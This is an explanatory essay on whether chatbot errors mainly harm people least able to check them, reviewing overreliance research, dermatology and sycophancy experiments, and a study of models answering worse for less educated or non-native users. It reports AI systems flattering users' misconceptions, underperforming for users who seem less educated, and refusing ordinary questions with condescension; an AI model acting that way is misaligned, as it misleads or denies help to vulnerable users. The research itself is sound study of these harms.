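# Whether harm from AI errors falls mainly on the people least able to check them

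## What does it mean for AI errors to harm most those least able to check them?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots and search engines use them to answer questions, including questions about health, money and the law. Some answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Readers therefore need some other way to notice errors, and some are much better at this than others. The harm may fall mainly on people who know least about the subject, read the language least well or have nobody else to ask.

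In January 2026 the Guardian reported on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said this was the opposite of the right advice and might raise a patient's risk of dying, according to the technology site Stuff (2026). Search Engine Journal quoted Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK, who called the advice "completely incorrect". It also reported Google's reply that the vast majority of the summaries are factual and helpful, and that many of the newspaper's examples came from incomplete screenshots. Google then switched the summaries off for certain medical queries.

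A dietitian on a cancer ward would have caught this mistake at once, but a newly diagnosed patient probably would not, because "eat less fat" sounds like ordinary health advice. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), the entry on the case in an international register of AI incidents, describes users as at risk of harm. That wording is accurate because the summary could only have hurt a patient who searched, received the wrong answer, believed it and changed what they ate.

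### Four factors

Those steps suggest a simple way to write down the harm a person can expect over, say, a year:

*H = N × e × f × L*

Here *N* is the number of consequential questions the person asks, *e* the share of answers that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong answers that the person follows, and *L* the average loss from each wrong answer followed. Because *L* covers only errors the person acted on, it excludes some of the most dangerous errors if people check harder when a lot is at stake.

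A lawsuit from July 2026 involves the last two factors. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. OpenAI says that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. If the allegation is true, he followed the advice and nearly died as a result, whereas the same advice about a sprained ankle would have left him sore for a few days.

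Suppose Ruth and Daniel each ask a chatbot 100 important questions. Ruth gets 5 wrong answers and follows 30% of them, so she acts on 1.5. Daniel gets 8 and follows 70%, so he acts on 5.6, which is 3.7 times as many. He gets more wrong answers than Ruth (a factor of 1.6), but more of the difference arises because he is more likely to follow them (a factor of 2.3).

The order is easy to reverse. If Ruth uses the chatbot for everything and asks 400 questions to Daniel's 100, she acts on 6 wrong answers, which is more than he does. If they both ask 100 questions, but each mistake costs Daniel £100 and Ruth, who runs a business, £400, she loses £600 and he loses £560. Smaller differences are enough if they combine. Ruth also loses £600 if she asks twice as many questions as Daniel and loses twice as much per mistake.

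Better models reduce the total number of wrong answers people act on, but do not necessarily change the ratio between users. If both error rates fall by 90%, Daniel still acts on 3.7 times as many wrong answers as Ruth. The ratio might even fall, because the errors that remain in a good model may be ones Ruth cannot spot either.

The formula counts only harm, not what people gain from correct answers or lose by ignoring them. Daniel could have the worst *H* and still be better off with the chatbot than without it.

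### Per error, per answer, or in total

Someone who says that AI errors harm the least able most could mean any of three things.

- More harm per error: give Ruth and Daniel the same wrong answer, and Daniel loses more on average, because he is likelier to follow it or because following it costs him more (*f × L*).
- More harm per answer, which also takes in how often each of them gets a wrong answer to begin with (*e × f × L*).
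- A larger share of all harm, which depends as well on how much each group uses chatbots and how many people belong to it.

One person can suffer more harm per error than another but less harm per answer. Suppose Daniel asks mostly easy, well-documented questions, and only 2% of the answers he gets are wrong. He now acts on 1.4 wrong answers per hundred, compared with Ruth's 1.5. If each wrong answer they act on harms them equally, his harm per answer is slightly lower than hers, though his harm per error is still 2.3 times as high.

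The claim about shares is also ambiguous, because "mainly" could mean that a group suffers more than its proportional share of the harm or that it suffers most of the total. In a town of 900 Ruths and 100 Daniels, with the original figures, the Ruths act on 1,350 wrong answers and the Daniels on 560. The Daniels are a tenth of the people and suffer 29% of the mistakes, which is badly disproportionate, but most of the harm still falls on the Ruths. Evidence that a group suffers more than its share therefore does not establish that it suffers most of the harm.

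The claims also need different evidence. An experiment that shows everyone the same planted errors can measure how often people follow them, but it can't show whether some users get worse answers, because the experimenter sets the error rate. To test that, researchers have to ask a model the same questions while posing as different kinds of user. Claims about each group's share of the total harm need data on real use and real losses, which are much harder to collect.

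### Ability to check

Ability to check means being able to notice that an answer is wrong. It depends on knowledge of the subject, command of the language, access to other sources, and time, so it varies with the question as well as the person. A surgeon who would quickly spot a wrong drug dose is a lay user (a person without professional training in the subject asked about) when she asks whether her landlord can evict her.

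*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study involving several of these parts. The researchers gave 77 participants from two universities three tasks to do with a chatbot, and planted plausible misinformation in its answers. Participants could check a ranking of survival items against common sense, a summary of an article against its text, and a trip plan by searching online. Those who let few errors through tended to read the task closely at the start and edit what they pasted, while those who let many through copied whole sections. Some of the latter hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the misinformation. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor substitute for checking another source. The researchers chose time limits so that participants would need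 the chatbot to finish, which makes it hard to separate people who could not check from people who were in a hurry.

People who can check an AI's output don't always do so. In one American court case, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that an LLM had invented, although they had the training and databases to look them up. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use the case in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* to show that even skilled professionals accept plausible falsehoods, especially when time is short.

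A little knowledge may not always protect people from AI errors. Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, retells the case of a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide can take its place. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself. After three months of eating sodium bromide, he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. People with partial knowledge may act on answers that a complete novice would leave alone, though one case proves little, and a man who had never heard of chloride might have hurt himself some other way. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, and the remaining problem was what they left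 out. Lay users have even more trouble noticing an omission, because nothing on the screen is false.

### Overreliance and how researchers measure it

Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also count handing the system a decision it should not make. Overreliance differs from trust in being a behaviour rather than a feeling. A person may distrust a chatbot and still follow it because they have nothing better. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

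Counting how often people agree with an AI does not reveal whether they rely on it well. They may have held the same view already, or they may switch just as readily to bad advice as to good. Researchers therefore often ask participants for an answer first, show them the AI's answer, and ask again. Two measures come out of this, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Adoption of correct advice looks only at cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, and is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Resistance to wrong advice looks only at cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, and is the share in which the person kept their own answer. (The literature calls them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.)

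Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ruth and Daniel each disagree with the AI 40 times. For each of them, the AI is right in 30 of those cases and the person is right in the other 10.

| | Person wrong, AI right (30 cases) | Adoption of correct advice | Person right, AI wrong (10 cases) | Resistance to wrong advice | Switched, all 40 cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
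| Ruth | switches in 24 | 80% | keeps own answer in 8 | 80% | 26 | 32 |
| Daniel | switches in 18 | 60% | keeps own answer in 2 | 20% | 26 | 20 |

Ruth and Daniel both switch 26 times, so they would look equally reliant if we only counted switches. But Ruth ends up right in 32 cases and Daniel in 20.

Resistance to wrong advice can be measured only when the person started out right. When the AI errs, neither measure covers a patient who has no idea what to eat or who already holds a different wrong belief. People who know little about a subject will often be in that position. The share of wrong answers followed, *f* in the formula above, has to include those cases, so it can be much higher than the resistance figure implies.

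There is also little comparative evidence of this kind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 eligible experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Twenty recruited novices, and only two recruited people with experience of the domain or of AI. Most also posed questions with one right answer and gave one piece of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues think the older measures fail for chatbot conversations, which run over many turns and mix true statements with false ones, and they propose several replacements.

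### Training and evaluation

Wrong answers persuade partly because of how developers train models. In training on human feedback, often called RLHF, people compare or score a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A rater who cannot tell which answer is true will go by how the answers sound. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. The same training can amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes. Sycophancy affects how often a model is wrong as well as how often people follow its wrong answers. For example, a patient who writes "I should be cutting out fat, shouldn't I?" may get a worse answer than one who asks what to eat.

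Developers and researchers also need people to judge finished models. For medical questions, they may hire expert raters, such as physicians. An expert rater can see that the low-fat advice is wrong, but it is less clear whether she can predict who would act on it, particularly in context-blind evaluation, where she scores the answer knowing nothing about the person who will receive it.

Because experts are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores text in place of a human. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, had three models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database and counted an incident as overreliance only when all three agreed. One of the researchers then validated the ratings. They acknowledge that evidence of harm from overreliance on LLMs consists largely of isolated cases, and attribute this partly to the lack of good ways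 to measure it. That seems fair, but it means the problem could be larger or smaller than those cases suggest.

### Two older ideas

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully assess even after purchase. A car owner can tell that the engine now runs, but not whether it needed the expensive repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may not face this problem. They cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors may differ from their patients in other ways, however. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, report a field experiment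 in Athens in which taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the route on longer detours. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies the idea to LLMs, treating them as experts whose advice the consumer cannot adequately evaluate. The comparison is imperfect, because a dishonest mechanic profits from hiding the right answer, whereas a chatbot that errs may not have it. When no rule made experts liable for bad results in Erlei's market experiments, human consumers were generally less willing to approach an LLM expert than a human one. This suggests that people who know they cannot check answers may ask less, which would lower *N* and limit the harm.

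The knowledge gap hypothesis comes from research on newspapers. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that when more information flows into a society, people of higher social status absorb it faster, so the gap widens even though everyone may be learning. They measured status by education. In American polls between 1949 and 1965, belief that people would reach the moon rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but only to 38% among those with a grade-school education. None of these polls measured what respondents had read. Tichenor and colleagues offered five reasons for the gap: reading skill, existing knowledge, social contacts, selective attention, and print media's catering to educated readers. The first three look much like parts of the ability to check information. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot will rephrase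 an answer in simpler words for anyone who asks, and it might narrow gaps, as Tichenor and colleagues thought television might. But their hypothesis concerned how fast groups learn accurate news, and a group can learn it more slowly without ever acting on something false.

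## Do people who know less follow wrong answers more often?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed an AI's verdicts, some of them wrong, to lay people, medical students and physicians. Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026. Zewe summarizes it in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writing that non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors. The experiments show that lay people follow wrong answers, but they are less convincing about clinicians because the two groups did different tasks.

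### Lay people judging moles

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. Before starting, they read a guide to the warning signs and practised on two examples. A program trained on skin images also classified each photograph. The researchers picked the photographs so that the program was correct on 10 of each participant's 12, close to its real accuracy.

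Some participants saw only the verdict and the program's confidence in it. Others also received one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the areas that most influenced the program, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the program's verdict, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that verdict to a lay person.

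Many of the participants answered before they saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answers. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each kind of help, in percentage points. Its last column is calculated from the others, as explained below.

| Help given | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
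| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

These figures come from the preprint. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same figures, 13.4 and 21.1 points, from the journal version.

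Written reasons helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. Compared with showing the verdict alone, they widened the gap between the two situations by 11 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03). The extra damage they did when the AI was wrong was about 6 points, which might be chance (p = 0.11). So the experiment is good evidence that lay people follow wrong verdicts, and fairly good evidence that a fluent explanation makes them more responsive to whatever the AI concludes.

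The quality of the written reasons seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from written reasons rated poor than from heat maps or sets of similar photographs rated poor.

Nearly all of the average gain came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points as people mistook fewer of them for cancer. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

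### How accurate the AI has to be

An AI that people follow when it is wrong can still do more good than harm if it is right often enough. Both changes in each row of the table start from the same people's unaided accuracy, so they can be set against each other. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, written reasons raise accuracy on average when

*13.4p > 21.1(1 − p)*

which means when *p* is above about 61%. (With 10 right verdicts and 2 wrong ones, the same two numbers reproduce the overall gain of 7.7 points.)

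The break-even point is almost the same for all four kinds of help. Written reasons increase both the gains from a good AI and the losses from a bad one by roughly half.

It is also lower than the 70% that participants scored unaided. Someone who was equally likely to switch every time they disagreed with the AI would break even only if the AI were as accurate as they were. The gap suggests that lay people had some sense of which verdicts to reject. Alternatively, the photographs that fooled the program may also have been harder for people, who then had fewer right answers to lose.

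The calculation counts every mistake equally, but telling someone with melanoma that they have an ordinary mole is far worse than the reverse. If losing a right answer matters three times as much as gaining one, the break-even point rises to 83%, the accuracy of the AI in the experiment. The calculation also assumes people would follow a mediocre AI as readily as a good one. They might at first, but someone who kept discovering its mistakes would probably stop.

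Deferring to this AI was reasonable. A participant who copied every verdict would have scored 10 out of 12, or 83%, while those who combined the AI's judgement with their own averaged 76%. The less people know, the more they gain by copying a source that is usually right, but anyone who always copies it will also follow all its errors. People with a high *f* may therefore be making the best choice available to them when they know little about the subject.

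### Physicians diagnosing rashes

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin disease and listed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the rest showed one of 30 others. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

On this hard task, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without help and in about 33% with the AI's help. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever kind of explanation they received. Xu and colleagues infer that the physicians relied on their own expertise and training instead of the bad advice.

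That may be so, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. They were right 11.5% of the time, so copying every wrong diagnosis could have lowered their score on those cases by only about 11 points, whereas lay people had about 70 points to lose.

The two tasks also differ in whether switching to a wrong AI answer always lowers accuracy. If a patient has Lyme disease and a physician changes "eczema" to "psoriasis" on the AI's suggestion, the physician has followed bad advice, but accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. The mole task has only two possible answers, so anyone who first disagrees with a wrong AI answer is right and loses a point by switching to it.

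The physicians also often ranked another diagnosis above the AI's correct one. The AI was right in 79% of cases and their first diagnosis in 33%, so this happened in at least 46% of cases. They were more willing to list the correct diagnosis second or third. Counting all three diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 16% to about 60%. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to let it overrule them, whether it was right or wrong.

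### Physicians and medical students

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' photographs to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison because people of different expertise did the same task. They called a participant deferential if that person was right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for age, experience and other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13 points). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants with more knowledge of skin disease. Based on this comparison, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a firewall.

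The difference fits the claim that knowledge protects people, but it is modest and the measure is flawed. A student who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but names a different wrong disease is still counted as deferring to the AI. Because students know less than physicians, they will be miscounted this way more often even if they are equally sceptical. Counting how often each group adopted the AI's own wrong diagnosis would separate deference from ignorance.

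Like participants with more medical knowledge, those who did better on three short reasoning puzzles, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, were less likely to be deferential. Some of what protects people may be a habit of second-guessing, which people can have or lack whatever their medical training.

The study also found that the people who did worst unaided deferred to the AI most, but this finding has a similar problem. Lay participants who ended up wrong on both of the AI's errors had scored 65.8% unaided, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

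Weak performers may well defer more, but this result would look much the same if they did not, because the unaided score includes the same two photographs. Suppose that all participants are equally skilled, judge 70% of photographs correctly, and give up a right answer a quarter of the time when the AI contradicts it. Those who finish wrong on both photographs will, on average, have judged about 37% of the two correctly on their own, compared with 80% for everyone else. Over all 12 photographs, that difference produces a 7-point gap in unaided scores, about as large as the one in the experiment.

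People may also defer more when they see the AI's answer before forming their own judgement. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians became noticeably more deferential in this situation. In the preprint, the share of deferential lay people was about 8 percentage points higher when the AI's verdict came first. Among physicians who received written reasons, it was 19 points higher. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment, and final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The effect is plausible, but the study was probably too small to establish it.

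### Testing an explanation or believing it

Xu's explanation for the contrast between experts and novices is more persuasive than some of the statistics. He told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against their training, while non-experts use those reasons to form an opinion.

In one of the study's cases, the program mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's justification included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Lopsidedness is a real warning sign, and the guide that participants had read told them to look for it. A dermatologist would also know that some harmless moles look irregular, and could ask whether this one was irregular in the way a melanoma is. A lay person who checks the photograph finds that the criterion seems to fit and feels that the diagnosis has been confirmed. GPT-4V's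 explanations rarely cited features that were absent. More often they cited ambiguous ones, which are harder for a beginner to dismiss.

GPT-4V gave reasons for every verdict, right or wrong, so readers could not judge a verdict by whether it came with reasons. The chance that a verdict was right was 10 in 12, and only readers who could tell a good reason from a bad one had grounds to raise or lower that estimate after reading the reasons.

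The confidence ratings fit this account. Among physicians, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without any AI. Among lay people, written reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. This evidence is indirect, since the ratings don't show what people were thinking as they read.

Explanations don't help every expert either. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a test with 76 dermatologists, whose average accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four did better with the explanations and 20 did worse. Each dermatologist judged a limited number of cases, so some of those 20 probably did worse by chance.

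### Chatbots that agree with a mistaken user

The AI in these experiments gave its verdict without being told what the user thought. People usually do tell chatbots what they think, and a sycophantic chatbot may repeat a user's mistake as its own answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects novices.

The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each had 10 to 15 minutes to repair a faulty program that predicted people's incomes, and another 10 to 15 minutes to repair one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs and on the other with a chatbot that had no such instructions. Both chatbots ran on the same model and received the same notes on what the student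 had misunderstood.

Students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one with the ordinary chatbot, but 5% with the sycophantic chatbot, which was not reliably different from no improvement. They also acted on irrelevant or incorrect advice more often with the sycophantic chatbot. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

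The students also rated how sure they were of 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The number they got right was similar with both chatbots. But after using the sycophantic one, they were less sure of true statements, or surer of false ones.

The experiment does not isolate *f*, because the sycophantic chatbot gave worse answers as well as more agreeable ones. On questions that contained a misconception, an LLM judge found the ordinary chatbot more accurate in 68% of cases and the sycophantic one in 23%. The experiment also had no group of experts for comparison. Experts might have been just as easy to flatter, but they would have had fewer misconceptions for the chatbot to endorse, and that protects people even if they believe everything it says.

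In pilot tests, students who simply asked what was wrong with the code revealed little about their beliefs, and the two chatbots behaved alike. The researchers then asked participants to write down their own theories before they started. A complete beginner has no theory for a sycophantic chatbot to agree with. This suggests that people who know enough to form a wrong idea, but not enough to notice that it is wrong, may be in more danger. One example is the man who had studied some nutrition in college and replaced his table salt with bromide.

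The mole experiment offers weak evidence of the same pattern. Lay participants with some experience of skin disease were more confident than the rest but no more accurate, and they were 13.5 percentage points more likely to end up wrong on both of the AI's errors. But the difference fell below 5 points and was no longer significant in an analysis that included participants who saw the AI's verdict first.

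### Who bothers to check

Outside a laboratory, people who know nothing about a subject can still look it up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the six answers each participant saw were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

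The questions were obscure, such as which country has the most forest per person, or which single man-eating animal has killed the most people (a tigress, though the chatbot wrongly answered a mosquito). Few people could have known the answers already, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of knowing a subject. It is better evidence about the other parts of the ability to check, and about whether people use them.

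Many participants either checked answers regardless of the question or never felt the need to check. The decision depended more on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, than on anything about the answer itself. People with such habits do not check more when the risk is higher, so those who trust chatbots will miss wrong answers and those who distrust them will spend time confirming right ones.

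Participants who understood chatbots better were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This knowledge is separate from expertise in the subject and presumably easier to acquire. A retired teacher who knows that chatbots make things up may be less likely to accept a wrong medical answer than a biology student who doesn't know this.

Half the participants used a chatbot with a warm manner and half used a neutral one. The warm manner made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues think it affected people without their being aware of it, much as Bo's students failed to notice the flattery.

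Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching was not. This is surprising given the laboratory study in which people asked the same chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted its misinformation. One likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues chose the wrong answers themselves, so a second chatbot was not especially likely to repeat them. A second chatbot may help less with real errors, because chatbots trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

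Participants also earned only £0.10 for each question they answered, so they had little reason to spend five minutes reading about forests. People might check more carefully when more is at stake, such as before taking a drug or signing a lease. But in an earlier experiment that Yazan and colleagues describe, people who answered medical questions with an AI and web access still did worse than people who had no AI.

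### Specialists who were misled

If knowing a subject gave strong protection against wrong answers, specialists should be hard to mislead in their own field. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, 20 of whom had practised for at least ten years after finishing their specialist training.

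Each physician answered 16 written multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw answers from an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook before responding, along with the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported the AI's answer, they kept or changed their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

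Specialists adopted the AI's correct advice 64% of the time and resisted its wrong advice 65% of the time, so they gave up about a third of their correct answers when it contradicted them.

Physicians were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought that none of the cited passages supported the AI's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases (92%), but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought that at least one passage supported the AI's answer. The same judgement helped them when the AI was right, as they adopted its answer in 77% of cases when they thought a passage supported it and 34% when they did not.

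A dermatologist may see support for a wrong answer because, as Chanda and colleagues point out, a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. The physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that did contain it. According to Xu, experts test reasons against what they know, but this works only as far as their knowledge goes, and people tend to consult an AI about things at the limits of what they know.

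The contrast is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which citations looked supportive. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found the passages supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The physicians were also told not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other resources, which removed checks they would have at work. None of this changes the overall figure of 65%, although with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 51% and 78%.

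The specialists can be roughly compared with the lay people in the mole experiment, because both groups were right about 70% of the time unaided. When the program gave written reasons for a wrong verdict, lay people's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points. From 70%, that means they gave up about 30% of their right answers, compared with 35% for the specialists. If the photographs the program got wrong were also harder for people, and lay people unaided got only half of them right, their figure would be 42%. The tasks and AI systems were different, so this does not show that lay people and specialists are equally easy to mislead, but specialists answering hard questions in their own field do not look much safer than lay people sorting moles.

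Other research also finds that professionals follow wrong AI advice. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered clinicians' accuracy despite their training about AI, and another in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept an AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found AI advice misled physicians outside dermatology. They also describe an experiment in which primary care physicians used an AI that was right only 47% of the time, and the gap in their accuracy between patients with light and dark skin widened. The lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings are another example.

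Specialists do seem to get a warning some of the time. Chanda's physicians almost never abandoned a right answer when the cited evidence looked irrelevant to them. Lay users may get that warning less often. In another study that Chanda and colleagues cite, non-experts said they trusted answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. If most citations look supportive to lay users, the 35% resistance that specialists showed in their worst cases could be closer to what lay users manage in ordinary cases, though Chanda's experiment included no lay users.

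## Do chatbots give worse answers to some users than to others?

In the mole and rash experiments, every participant faced about the same share of wrong answers. A real chatbot might make more mistakes for some people than others, even when they ask the same question in English, because it responds to everything in a message, including spelling, dialect, tone and anything users reveal about themselves.

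Perez and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022 in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They told the model that the user was either very educated or very uneducated and looked for "sandbagging", in which a model endorses misconceptions or gives incorrect information to people who seem less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out that this work used only one set of questions and tested models that were not available to the public. The earlier study also reported no baseline, so readers could not tell whether uneducated users lost accuracy or educated users gained it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues filled these gaps with their own experiment, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026.

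### The same questions with different biographies

Poole-Dayan and colleagues took 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They put a short first-person biography before each question and, as a control, also asked the questions without one. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which is a much smaller model.

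The main test used four invented users. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston, and Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, and Alexei, from a Russian village, have little schooling, and Alexei's English is also limited. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than in the control. On SciQ, Claude did clearly worse for the less educated users, there was weak evidence that Llama 3 did worse for Alexei, and GPT-4's small drops could have been chance. Accuracy fell most for Alexei. MIT News' *Study*, the university's summary, overstates the result for GPT-4 by describing significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions.

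These four people differ in much more than education and English. In a more controlled test, the researchers wrote two pairs of biographies, one pair about an American and the other about an Iranian. Within each pair, the hobbies were the same, the wording was very similar, and only the education level changed. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Claude, TruthfulQA | Claude, SciQ | Llama 3, TruthfulQA | Llama 3, SciQ |
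|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 96.2 | 78.2 | 95.6 | 44.1 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 79.9 | 95.4 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 80.4 | 96.0 | 77.4 | 94.8 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 79.1 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 91.7 | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 80.2 | 95.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy dropped far more for users with both traits than for users with only one. On SciQ, it scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated American, and no lower for the educated Iranian. If these effects were additive, Claude would have scored about 92% for the less educated Iranian, but it scored 69%.

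None of GPT-4's differences in the table are significant. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ for the educated American than for the less educated one, so its results are hard to read as bias against the uneducated. In another test, using biographies adapted from the web pages of real PhD students, Llama 3 scored 89% to 90% for educated Americans. A small model's score can apparently drop by 20 points or not at all depending on which educated American's biography it is given, so incidental details may matter as much as the trait the biography is meant to convey.

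The other test used biographies of men and women from the United States, Iran and China. When the biographies described PhD students, country made essentially no difference to GPT-4 or Llama 3. Claude did worse for the Iranians on both TruthfulQA and SciQ, but on TruthfulQA it did better for the Chinese students than with no biography. When the biographies described people from the same countries with little schooling, all three models scored significantly lower on SciQ. GPT-4 fell from 96% to between 93% and 94%, and Llama 3 from 89% to between 74% and 77%. Claude fell from 96% to 92% for the Americans, about 84% for the Chinese and 80% for the Iranians.

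### Refusing Alexei, or imitating him

A refusal counts as a wrong answer in these scores. GPT-4 almost never refused. Claude refused 3.61% of questions in the control and almost 11% when the user was foreign and less educated. For example, it would not tell a man from a Russian village when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. It declined another question, saying that the terminology was technical and "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.74% of those Claude gave to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

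Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 points below the control across the five biographies of less educated Iranians and Chinese. Its refusal rate for less educated foreigners rose by about 7 points, so refusals may explain roughly two-thirds of the loss. Refusing to answer these users is unfair, but it is a different harm from misleading them, because they cannot act on a wrong answer if they receive none.

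Some of the replies raise a more basic doubt about whether Claude was answering the user or playing him. One ends by saying that "this ol' boy's expertise lies more in automotive repair and wood whittlin'", which are Jimmy's hobbies, so Claude seems to be speaking as Jimmy. The prompt contained a biography, a question and an instruction to pick one of the answers, but it did not make clear that the biography described the user. When a model treats the biography as a part to play, its mistakes reflect how it portrays an uneducated person's knowledge, not how it would treat an uneducated user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues class such replies as mockery and do not estimate how often Claude was playing a part. Their study involved no real users, and they acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results, and that people don't usually introduce themselves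 to chatbots this way.

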